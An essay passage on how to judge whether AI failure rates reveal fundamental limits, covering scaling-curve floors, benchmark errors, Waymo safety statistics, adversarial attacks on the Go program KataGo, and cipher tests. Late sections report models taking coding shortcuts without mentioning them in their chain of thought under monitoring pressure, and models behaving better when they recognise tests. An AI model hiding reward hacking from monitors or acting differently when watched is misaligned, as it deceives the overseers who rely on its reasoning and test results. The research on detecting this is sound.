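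The most useful test is to change details that shouldn't matter, because that directly checks whether a method is general. Bare outlines revealed that the network was comparing textures. But it can be hard to know which details shouldn't matter. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. They took this as a sign that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires the solver to count positions, which language models did badly without outside tools. If so, the new puzzles tested counting as well as analogy. Block's machine would pass any test of this kind that fits into an hour, because its list includes every rewording.

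### When is "people make that mistake too" a fair defence?

Webb and colleagues relied on a distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance is the actual use of it. The phrase "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out" obeys the rules of English, but most listeners get lost in it. Chomsky attributed this to limited memory rather than ignorance of the rules. With a pencil and some time, people can work out who pointed out whom without learning more grammar.

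For the same reason, nobody concludes that an accountant who occasionally gets a sum wrong can't do arithmetic. Firestone argued that machines should be judged in a similar way, and looked to research on infants and animals for methods. Babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they apparently expect things to fall. They apparently drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity.

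Such excuses can also turn out to be wrong. Chimpanzees might have failed to learn English only because their vocal tracts can't produce it, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it much more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence itself.

For comparisons between machines and people, Firestone recommended giving machines human limitations, giving people the machines' limitations, or fitting the task to each. For example, a network labelled a meaningless pattern of stripes "crossword puzzle", which seems less absurd given that it had to pick from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a few labels from that list, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

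Researchers have made the same kind of correction for language models. Lakretz and colleagues found that people outperformed models at matching verbs to subjects in nested sentences much like Chomsky's. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against the related double standard of overlooking people's slips while expecting near-perfect scores from a network. One can count or discount errors, provided one treats people and models alike and tests them under matching conditions.

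The defence is fair when someone can identify and remove what got in the way. Geiping and colleagues built a language model that can make more or fewer passes over a problem before it answers. In one problem, someone putting glow sticks into jars needed larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big after a few passes, and "glow sticks" after more. Only the amount of computation had changed, so the first answer was poor evidence that the model couldn't solve the problem.

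However, the help must not do the job itself. A model that can count only by running a counting program still can't count on its own. Whether that matters depends on whether the question is about the model or the product people use.

The defence becomes untestable when nobody can describe the obstacle except as whatever caused the mistake. Someone could insist that a model understands cause and effect perfectly and blame each wrong answer on "interference", so that no result could count against the claim. Block noticed a subtler version of the problem. A critic might argue that people, unlike his machine, could converse for any length of time if they had unlimited memory. This assumes that memory is a separate part that could be enlarged. It may be so integrated with the machinery for language that the idea of adding more makes no sense.

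Alexander attributed 4o's trouble with the fox to something like limited memory. But as he admitted, the model has access to the prompt the whole time, so it is not obvious what it runs out of. His explanation is still testable, because he predicted that planning and checking would fix the problem.

A low failure rate makes the defence more plausible, but it can't replace this kind of test. A model that gets 1% of sums wrong might have a general method that it occasionally misapplies, or a method that always fails on the same 1% of sums. An accountant who repeats a sum will usually correct a slip, but will get the same wrong answer again if the method has a gap.

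## What can a falling failure rate show statistically?

An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable it is, and multiplying your earlier odds by this ratio gives your new odds. If you think a fundamental limit and steady improvement are equally likely, and then observe something three times as probable under a limit as under steady improvement, your odds of a limit become three to one.

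### Predictions that both sides make

Critics often predict that the next model will still sometimes make a certain mistake. This is practically certain whether there is a fundamental limit or the failure rate is halving with every generation. Even a model that fails on 1.25% of questions has less than a one in 100,000 chance of answering 1,000 of them without a failure. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, so a correct prediction barely changes the odds between the two explanations. Optimists gain just as little from predicting that the next model will fail less often, because the failure rate can also fall when there is a limit, as long as it is still well above that limit. In 2022, Marcus and Alexander both expected GPT-4 to be better than GPT-3 and still make mistakes, so those outcomes could do little to favor either side.

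The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo reaches a similar conclusion by asking how demanding a test was. In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025), she says a claim has passed a severe test if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. The claim that a method has a fundamental limit can't fail a test that consists of finding one more mistake, so passing that test doesn't support the claim.

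Severity also depends on how people looked for their evidence. A critic who tries 300 new prompts will very probably find a failure they can publish whether the model fails 1% or 20% of the time, so the published failure does little to show which rate is right. Marcus's prediction for the end of 2027 was so safe for the same reason. People who prefer likelihood ratios can reach the same conclusion by also counting the prompts the model got right.

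A claim that failure rates have a floor can be severely tested only if it specifies how low that floor is. If a critic predicts that a failure rate will never go below 2%, a model that fails 1% of the time refutes it. The claim that there is some floor, however low, is much harder to refute, because no finite test can rule out every floor above zero.

### How hard is it to detect a floor?

Researchers who study scaling often describe a failure rate with this curve:

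error = floor + *A* × *C*^(−α)

*C* is again the factor by which computing power has grown. *A* is how far the first model's failure rate lies above the floor, and α determines how quickly that excess shrinks as computing power grows.

Suppose each generation uses ten times as much computing power as the last. With no floor, *A* = 20% and α = 0.30, the failure rate halves each generation. With a floor of 2%, *A* = 18% and α = 0.35, the part of the failure rate above the floor shrinks to four ninths of its previous size each generation, from 18% to 8% and then 3.6%. The last column of the table gives the number of test questions needed to tell the two curves apart.

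| Generation | Failure rate with no floor | Failure rate with a 2% floor | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | no number is enough |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | no number is enough |
| 3 | 5% | 5.6% | about 12,700 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 3.6% | about 2,000 |
| 5 | 1.25% | 2.7% | about 720 |

These numbers use the conventional standards of 5% significance and 80% power. In other words, if there is no floor, the test has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting that hypothesis, and if the floor is 2%, the test has an 80% chance of detecting it. A standard approximation is

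*n* = 7.84 × (average of *p*(1 − *p*) for the two rates) ÷ (difference between the rates)²

where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. At the third generation, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.0475 for one rate and 0.0525 for the other, which averages 0.05. The rates differ by 0.00556, so *n* is 7.84 × 0.05 ÷ 0.0000309, or about 12,700. At the fifth generation the average is 0.0193 and the difference is 0.0145, which gives about 720. Other versions of the formula give between 600 and 800 for the fifth generation.

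Many benchmarks, the standard question sets that developers use to compare models, have only a few hundred or a few thousand questions. Suppose the third model takes a test of 1,000 questions and fails 50, as the curve without a floor predicts. The likelihood ratio in favour of that curve is only about 1.4. If the fifth model takes the same test and fails 12, the ratio is more than 200, so waiting two generations gives much stronger evidence.

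Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that we know both curves in advance. In practice, people have to estimate the floor from the same failure rates. With three equally spaced generations and rates *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃, the curve passes through all three points if

floor = (*r*₁*r*₃ − *r*₂²) ÷ (*r*₁ + *r*₃ − 2*r*₂)

If the true failure rates are 20%, 10% and 5%, the formula correctly gives a floor of zero. But on a test of 1,000 questions, the second model has about a one in six chance of failing 9% or fewer. If its measured rate is 9%, the formula gives a floor of 2.7%, although the real floor is still zero. With only two generations, as in Walters and Wilder's citation test, any floor below the second rate fits the data.

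### What floors have researchers found?

Published curves often have the same problem. In *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, Ignatov (2026) analysed 117 sets of results, typically with 11 measurements each, that relate AI models' errors to resources such as computing power, size and running time. When Ignatov fitted a curve with a floor, the floor was typically about 96% of the error, which would mean the models had almost nothing left to gain. But simulated results with a true floor of zero could produce the same 96%. The fitted floor ranged from 1% to 98% of the error, depending on the shape of the decline.

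Ignatov compares this to estimating what fraction of patients a treatment has cured. If doctors follow patients for only two years, those who have not relapsed may be cured or may relapse in the third year. Similarly, a slow decline over a short range of computing power can look like a fast decline that has nearly reached its floor.

Researchers who fit curves to language models' scores therefore often have to assume either that there is a floor or that there isn't. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) at Apple assumed there isn't one. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested the models on twelve benchmarks. Their formula is −log *Q* = *A* ÷ *C*^α, where *Q* is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests. When a model is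 nearly always right, −log *Q* is almost the same as its failure rate, so the formula is close to the curve above with the floor set to zero.

They fitted the formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average. A more flexible formula, whose accuracy can level off below 100%, was off by 2.5 points. Each formula did better on six of the twelve benchmarks, so we can't tell from these experiments whether there is a floor. The models tested were also much smaller than the largest models, and an error of two points is as large as the floor in the worked example.

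Assuming that error rates level off above zero has also worked well. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) fitted curves to the error rates of models that match pictures with text, and curves with such a floor fitted consistently better than curves without one. This could reflect a limit of the models, flaws in the test or a narrow range of computing power, and the fit alone can't show which.

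Many of the floors in the scaling literature are floors on a model's loss, which measures how little probability the model gave to the text that came next. Even a perfect model should have a loss above zero, because most sentences can continue in several ways. Somebody who writes "I'd like a cup of" may want tea or coffee, and failing to predict which is not a mistake in the way that inventing a source is. Krajewski and colleagues left the floor out of their formula for accuracy because a question with one right answer has no such uncertainty.

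Estimates of the floor in loss also depend heavily on the formula used. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models that write computer programs, and one gave a substantial floor while the other gave a floor near zero. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) put the floor for one collection of recent text only 5% below the best model's loss. It also tried four different floors, and some of its results changed depending on which one it used.

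Extra context can lower even a real floor, as the name of the town did for the postcode. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the floor in loss into a part that more context would remove and a part that would remain. Without the extra context, a larger model would do no better, so the failure would look permanent to anyone who varied only the model's size.

### Wrong answer keys

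Some floors come from the test. If 5% of a benchmark's questions have a wrong answer in the key, a model that is always right will appear to fail 5% of the time. The model whose true failure rates were 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25% would have measured rates of 24%, 14.5%, 9.8%, 7.4% and 6.2% if it were also marked wrong on every faulty question. Those measured rates look very much like those of a method approaching its limit.

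In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from fifteen benchmarks that developers had largely stopped using because models scored so well. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one got wrong. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular collection of school maths problems, were faulty, and leading models were scoring about 95% on it. In one faulty question, a farmer has ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty by the end. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

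Even after Vendrow and colleagues corrected or removed the faulty questions, on most of the benchmarks no model got every question right. In one question, somebody stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models thought "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. When asked which of two events came second, several models gave the first event more than 85% of the time on certain questions. Developers had been treating the last few per cent of errors as noise, which made systematic mistakes easy to miss. These were the models of January 2025, so the particular mistakes may be gone, but systematic mistakes can be missed in this way whenever a benchmark is nearly solved.

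On four of the benchmarks, including GSM8K, the share of faulty questions was higher than the leading models' reported failure rates, so the models were getting credit for some questions that had no good answer. They may have guessed what the question's author meant or seen the published answers in training. Vendrow and colleagues probably undercounted the faulty questions, because their method would miss one if every model gave the answer in the key.

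### Jumps that depend on the scale

Scoring methods can also make steady progress look like a long failure followed by a sudden success. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They said nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. If they are right, a failure rate that has stayed near 100% for years is weak evidence of a fundamental limit, because it might soon fall sharply.

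In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from the choice of measure. Imagine a sum whose answer has ten digits. Five successive models get each digit wrong 40%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5% of the time, independently of the other digits. If an answer counts as correct only when all ten digits are right, the models score 0.6%, 11%, 35%, 60% and 78%. Someone who tested only the first model this way would say that it couldn't do sums at all and would be surprised by the third, even though the failure rate per digit halved with each model. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing suitable measures.

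The survey questioned this, arguing that some tasks, such as modular arithmetic (the clock arithmetic described earlier), still show jumps after the change of measure. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, objected to the smooth measures themselves. One of these is the Brier score, which penalises a model for putting probability on wrong answers, so lower is better. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that always chooses the first option with full confidence scores about 1.5, and a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, although neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Du and colleagues compared models by their loss instead of their size and found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain threshold, which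 remained even when they used smooth measures.

Schaeffer and colleagues were right that the scoring method can produce a jump, but not every jump comes from it. Scoring each digit is more useful for forecasting, because it reveals progress before the final scores move, while scoring the whole answer is more useful to an accountant, for whom a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. The same arithmetic applies to tasks with many steps, where the chance of failing at each step is called the hazard rate.

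An ordinary graph can also suggest a floor where there isn't one, because rates of 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25% look like a curve that is flattening out. On a logarithmic scale, where every halving covers the same distance, these rates form a straight line, while the rates with a 2% floor still level off as they approach 2%.

### What can a test with no failures show?

When a model completes a test without failing, the result limits how high its failure rate is likely to be, though the rate may not be zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives almost exactly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, you can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. A developer who wants to show with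 this confidence that a dangerous behaviour occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 requests therefore needs about 30,000 trials without seeing it.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human death rate per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

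In a harder case, where the cars really caused 20% fewer deaths than people, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars, and would need other kinds of evidence as well. By the same calculation, improvement gets harder to measure as it continues, because safer cars take longer to have enough crashes to count.

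Ten years later, one company has nearly covered that distance. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and it reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on the same streets, or about three crashes instead of 58. Although three is a small number, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The rule of three applies neatly to the three cities where Waymo had no such crashes at all:

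| City | Miles driven, in millions | Waymo's rate is probably below | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The rates are serious crashes per million miles. In Los Angeles, the absence of serious crashes is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. In Austin, it is barely enough to support that conclusion. In Atlanta, it is very little evidence, because average human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of covering the same distance without a serious crash.

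Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison of death rates. The figure of 275 million miles does not apply, because it assumes no deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, was thrown into the path of another car and died, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. This death counts because Waymo's comparisons include crashes regardless of fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and each further death raises it again.

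Waymo chose the methods behind its own figures, but independent research found a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is weak evidence of a problem because it rests on about 555,000 miles, as Collision Repair Mag reported. At the average human rate in the study, that distance would produce only about two crashes.

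These comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo has had a more persistent problem. In May 2026, the company restricted its freeway service after cars drove into closed construction zones, and it made changes to prevent this. On 5 November, three cars entered another closure near San Francisco. Six days later, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, so these incidents would not have appeared in the company's crash figures even if the figures had included freeways.

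Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo changes its software and vehicles so often that old miles may not reflect how today's cars perform. Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent, and that dividing them by software version would leave too few for a reliable comparison. Both points are fair, and anyone who tracks a failure across AI models faces the same choice. Pooling the versions gives a more precise average, but one that includes outdated versions, while testing only the latest version gives a current figure with a wider margin of error. With either method, finding out whether the changes after May made Waymo's cars less likely to enter a construction zone would also require knowing how many construction zones they handled correctly before and after.

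## When does the measured rate fall although the failure remains?

A failure rate is an average, so it can fall a long way while the system gets no better at one kind of input. For example, if 99% of inputs are common and 1% are rare, a new model that improves only on the common ones can have a much lower failure rate and still fail on the rare ones as often as before.

| | Old model | New model |
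|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on common inputs | 10% | 0.1% |
| Failure rate on rare inputs | 90% | 90% |
| Overall failure rate | 10.8% | 1.0% |
| Share of all failures that come from rare inputs | 8% | 90% |

The overall rate falls by more than 90%, yet both models fail on 90% of rare inputs. If the developer had instead eliminated failures on rare inputs and left the failure rate on common inputs unchanged, the overall rate would have fallen only from 10.8% to 9.9%.

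This is the most credible form of the persistence argument: progress on in-distribution inputs, which make up most tests, is weak evidence of progress on out-of-distribution ones. In the example, if each later model cut the failure rate on common inputs by a factor of ten, the overall rate would level off at about 0.9%, and the curve would not show that the remaining failures came from a single kind of input.

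The overall rate also depends on what people use the model for. If new uses raise the share of rare inputs from 1% to 10%, the overall failure rate will rise from 1.0% to 9.1% even though the model hasn't changed.

Models may also improve on rare inputs. The example assumes that the failure rate on these inputs stays at 90%, and the overall rate can hardly test that assumption. Suppose the new model's failure rate on rare inputs were really 80%. The overall rate would then be 0.9% instead of 1.0%, and by the formula in the last section, detecting the difference would take about 74,000 randomly chosen questions. About 100 questions would be enough if the test contained only rare inputs. Reporting failure rates separately for each type of input, as with GPT-4's invented books and book chapters, is therefore much better than reporting one average from a bigger test.

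Measuring failure rates separately for each type of input only works if someone knows which types to separate. If a model always fails on a kind of input that makes up one in a million, a test of 100,000 random inputs has less than a 10% chance of containing even one. Developers have to search for such failures deliberately. A search can show that a failure exists and how easy it is to cause, but not how often ordinary users will run into it, so developers need random sampling as well.

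### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

The clearest real case comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program released in 2019, plays far better than any human champion under normal conditions. To choose each move, it combines a neural network, which learned mainly by playing against itself, with a search through possible continuations.

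Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could also run KataGo's network on any position to see how KataGo would respond, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

The first attack exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind on points, and won 99.9% of games. The researchers then added one line of conventional code that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attack lost all of its next 1,000 games.

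The researchers then repeated the training against the protected version, which produced a different attack. The attacking program gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's network typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting.

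Increasing KataGo's computation about 2,400-fold, to 10 million positions per move, reduced its failure rate by only about a quarter. It still lost 72% of 50 games, and each move would take over an hour even on expensive home equipment.

The attacking program plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. People can also copy its strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone.

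Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years before this, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness. It therefore did not affect KataGo's results in ordinary games, and years of improvement in ordinary play had given no sign of it. Against an opponent who knew what to do, however, KataGo's failure rate on rings was close to 100%.

Go is too complex for any program to play perfectly, so KataGo must fail somewhere, like the systems in section 3's impossibility proofs. The existence of a winning strategy against it is therefore no surprise. It was surprising that finding this weakness took only about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and that amateurs don't share it.

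### Did the repairs work?

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attack won none of 50 games against the latest version. By the rule of three, that result alone is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The bigger problem, as with "strawberry" and "cranberry", was that the test covered only the known example and not its close variants. When Wang and colleagues trained the attacking program further against the repaired KataGo, it won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo was searching much more deeply than in the 50-game test.

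Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, therefore trained new attacks against each repaired version they tested. They examined three kinds of repair:

- **More practice on known attacks.** KataGo's developer kept adding positions as people found new ones, including positions from the researchers' own attacks.
- **An arms race.** The researchers trained KataGo against an attacking program, trained the attacking program against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds.
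- **A new network design.** KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Its developer suspected that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group was safe, which broke down on large groups. The researchers replaced it with a transformer, the design behind most language models, which can relate distant points on the board directly.

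The table shows how the new attacks did.

| Version of the program | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | not cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

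The attack in the first row was a new kind. It tricked KataGo into giving away two stones where the rules then stopped it from taking one back. The other attacks all used rings that differed in size and in the stones inside. A person would barely notice these differences and could handle each version equally easily. This suggests that KataGo had learned to defend against particular shapes without learning the general idea of a ring, which is much better evidence of a wrong mechanism than the fact that it still sometimes lost.

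The repairs did make KataGo harder to beat. The cyclic attack that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo searched sixteen times as many positions, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. After the nine-round arms race, the attack that won 81% of games against a shallow search won at most 4% when the program searched 4,096 positions per move. Another attack did work against deep searches, and it took about a quarter of the computing power used for the defended program. So the failure rate on these rare inputs had fallen, but much less than the tests against old attacks implied.

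The transformer result counts against the developer's explanation. When searching 512 positions per move, the transformer lost 2.5% of games even to the original attack, which had never been trained against it. Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks were not the cause, though they allowed that a much deeper transformer might still solve the problem. They suspected self-play. A program that plays only against itself may never face the moves that would expose its errors in judging rings.

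Tseng and colleagues thought that training a Go program against a large enough collection of attacks might protect it fully. If they are right, the remaining failure reflects a limit of one training method, and another method could remove it. The obstacle was that finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them in their repeated rounds of attack and defense. They also suggested training methods that maintain a varied population of opponents.

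*ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers direct evidence that performance on rare inputs can improve. Two small networks, one convolutional and the other a hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers, were trained on a million games by strong human amateurs. Each then played 720 games against the cyclic attack, starting from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The attack beat the convolutional network in 70% of games and the hybrid in 24%. When the two networks played each other, the hybrid won only 57% of games. Ordinary strength improved modestly while a rare failure fell by about two thirds, the opposite of what happens in the mixture example. But the attacking program had not adapted to the new network, and the KataGo results show how much such adaptation can matter.

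KataGo itself switched to transformers in 2026. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These improvements in ordinary games give little reason to think that the weakness has gone, since the earlier transformer lost 78% of games to an adapted attack. The fair test would be to train a new attack against these networks.

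### When a failure goes unmentioned

Penalties can lower a failure's measured rate by teaching a model to produce outputs that monitors miss. AI companies often read a model's chain of thought to check for shortcuts, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

Google saw the problem in a small training run that was not part of any released model. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally also applied to the chain of thought. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

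If the number of shortcuts rose at the same rate as the telltale features, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the later 126, so unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Counting words would have shown a fall of 61%, counting openly discussed shortcuts would have shown a fall of about 10%, and checking the solutions would have shown a rise of 26%.

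In a comparable Google run where the training process no longer had access to the chain of thought, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model, and features associated with shortcuts don't prove that the model took them. Still, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

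A weakness can go unmeasured until someone builds a test for it. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control what appears in its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

### When a model recognises a test

Models can also distort the measured rate when they recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI says this awareness has already affected the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

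A model's measured failure rate can fall sharply if it gets better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured failure rate is 8%. If its successor recognises 80%, the measured rate falls to 2%, although both models misbehave equally often in real use. A developer could mistake the drop for the effect of safety training, especially if the same training made the model better at spotting tests.

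One remedy is to report the failure rate separately for trials where the model shows no sign of having recognised the test. In the example, that rate would be 10% for both models. But the signs usually come from the chain of thought, and a model can act on something without writing it down, as in Google's run. If the model recognised the test in some of these trials without showing it, the corrected rate will still be too low.

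Another approach is to test whether a model has learned to please whatever is grading it, because such a model may behave well in every graded test and badly elsewhere. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a method for detecting such models, published in July 2026 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The researchers take versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards successful answers. They train each version on invented documents about the preferences of its grader and of some other authority, such as the user or the law. If later versions increasingly follow the grader's preferences over the other authority's, reinforcement learning has probably taught the model to seek the grader's approval.

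vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after this stage of training, and the effect did not appear. That is mildly good news about Olmo 3. It also means that nobody should assume that reinforcement learning always produces the problem, or that one model's result will carry over to another.

### How many failures does a low rate allow?

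The number of failures can grow while the failure rate falls, because the expected number is the rate multiplied by the number of uses. If a model fails once in 1,000 uses and people use it a million times a day, it will fail about 1,000 times a day. If its successor fails once in 10,000 uses but people use it 50 million times a day, it will fail about 5,000 times a day.

This makes lists of incidents poor evidence for the persistence argument. As more lawyers use chatbots, the number of court filings with invented citations could keep growing even while each citation becomes less likely to be false. A shrinking list wouldn't prove that the models had improved either, since people may have stopped using them for that purpose or stopped reporting the mistakes.

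The relevant number depends on who bears the harm and how severe it is. Someone deciding whether to trust a single answer needs the failure rate for that kind of question. A court system that has to deal with every false filing needs the total number. If even one failure would be unacceptable, what matters is the chance of at least one. A failure rate of one in a million gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in a million independent uses. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a rate of about one in 100 million.

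Multiplying the rate by the number of uses also assumes that people aren't trying to make the system fail. Suppose one use in 100,000 comes from somebody who knows an attack that works 90% of the time. With 50 million uses a day, that makes 500 attempts and about 450 failures a day, however rarely the model fails for everyone else. After Wang and colleagues made their attack public, other people used it to beat several top Go programs. Every copy of a model has the same parameters, so an attack that works on one will generally work on the others until the developer replaces them all.

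## What does it show if errors become fewer but keep the same pattern?

A new model can make far fewer mistakes than the old one and still make most of them on the same kinds of input. Critics then argue that whatever caused the old mistakes is still there. This is a better argument than pointing out that a failure still occurs, because a theory of how a model works can predict before testing which inputs will cause more errors than others.

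### Why should an improbable answer be harder?

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, a process called autoregression. In *Embers of autoregression*, which first appeared in 2023, McCoy, Yao and colleagues reasoned that this training should make a model do worse when the right answer is an improbable string of words, even on tasks that have nothing to do with probability.

One of the main examples was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, turns "stay here" into "fgnl urer". To decode it, you shift every letter back by the same amount, whatever the message says.

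A language model, however, looks for the most probable message given the coded letters. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to

P(coded letters | message) × P(message)

The first factor is how well a message fits the coded letters, and the second is how common it is in ordinary text. If the model computed the first factor perfectly, it would be zero for every message except the right one, and the second factor wouldn't matter. But a neural network rarely rules out the wrong messages completely, so a common message that nearly fits can score higher than an uncommon one that fits exactly.

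In one test, the coded sentence said that people's names were "chanted" for security reasons, and GPT-4 decoded the word as "changed". This could happen if, for example, GPT-4's reading of the letters made "chanted" 20 times as likely as "changed", but "changed" was 100 times as likely in such a sentence. The combined odds would be 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong word.

The results matched the prediction. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly but only 13% of jumbled ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When reversing a list of words, it scored 97% if the answer was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was an improbable one.

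McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do worse on rare versions of a task. People often use rot-13 to hide spoilers on puzzle forums, while a shift of 12 is no harder but over 100 times less common online. GPT-4 got at least half of the messages right with the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and fewer than 3% with any other. When given a message about a doctor of humanities, encoded with a shift of 10, it produced "To be or not to be". All five models in the sorting experiment were also better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order, which is about 150 times rarer in internet text.

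The counting results separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty. A list of 30 words should be slightly harder to count than a list of 29, but people write "30" far more often. Several models were most accurate when the answer was a multiple of ten, and GPT-4's accuracy correlated more closely with how common a number was than with how large it was.

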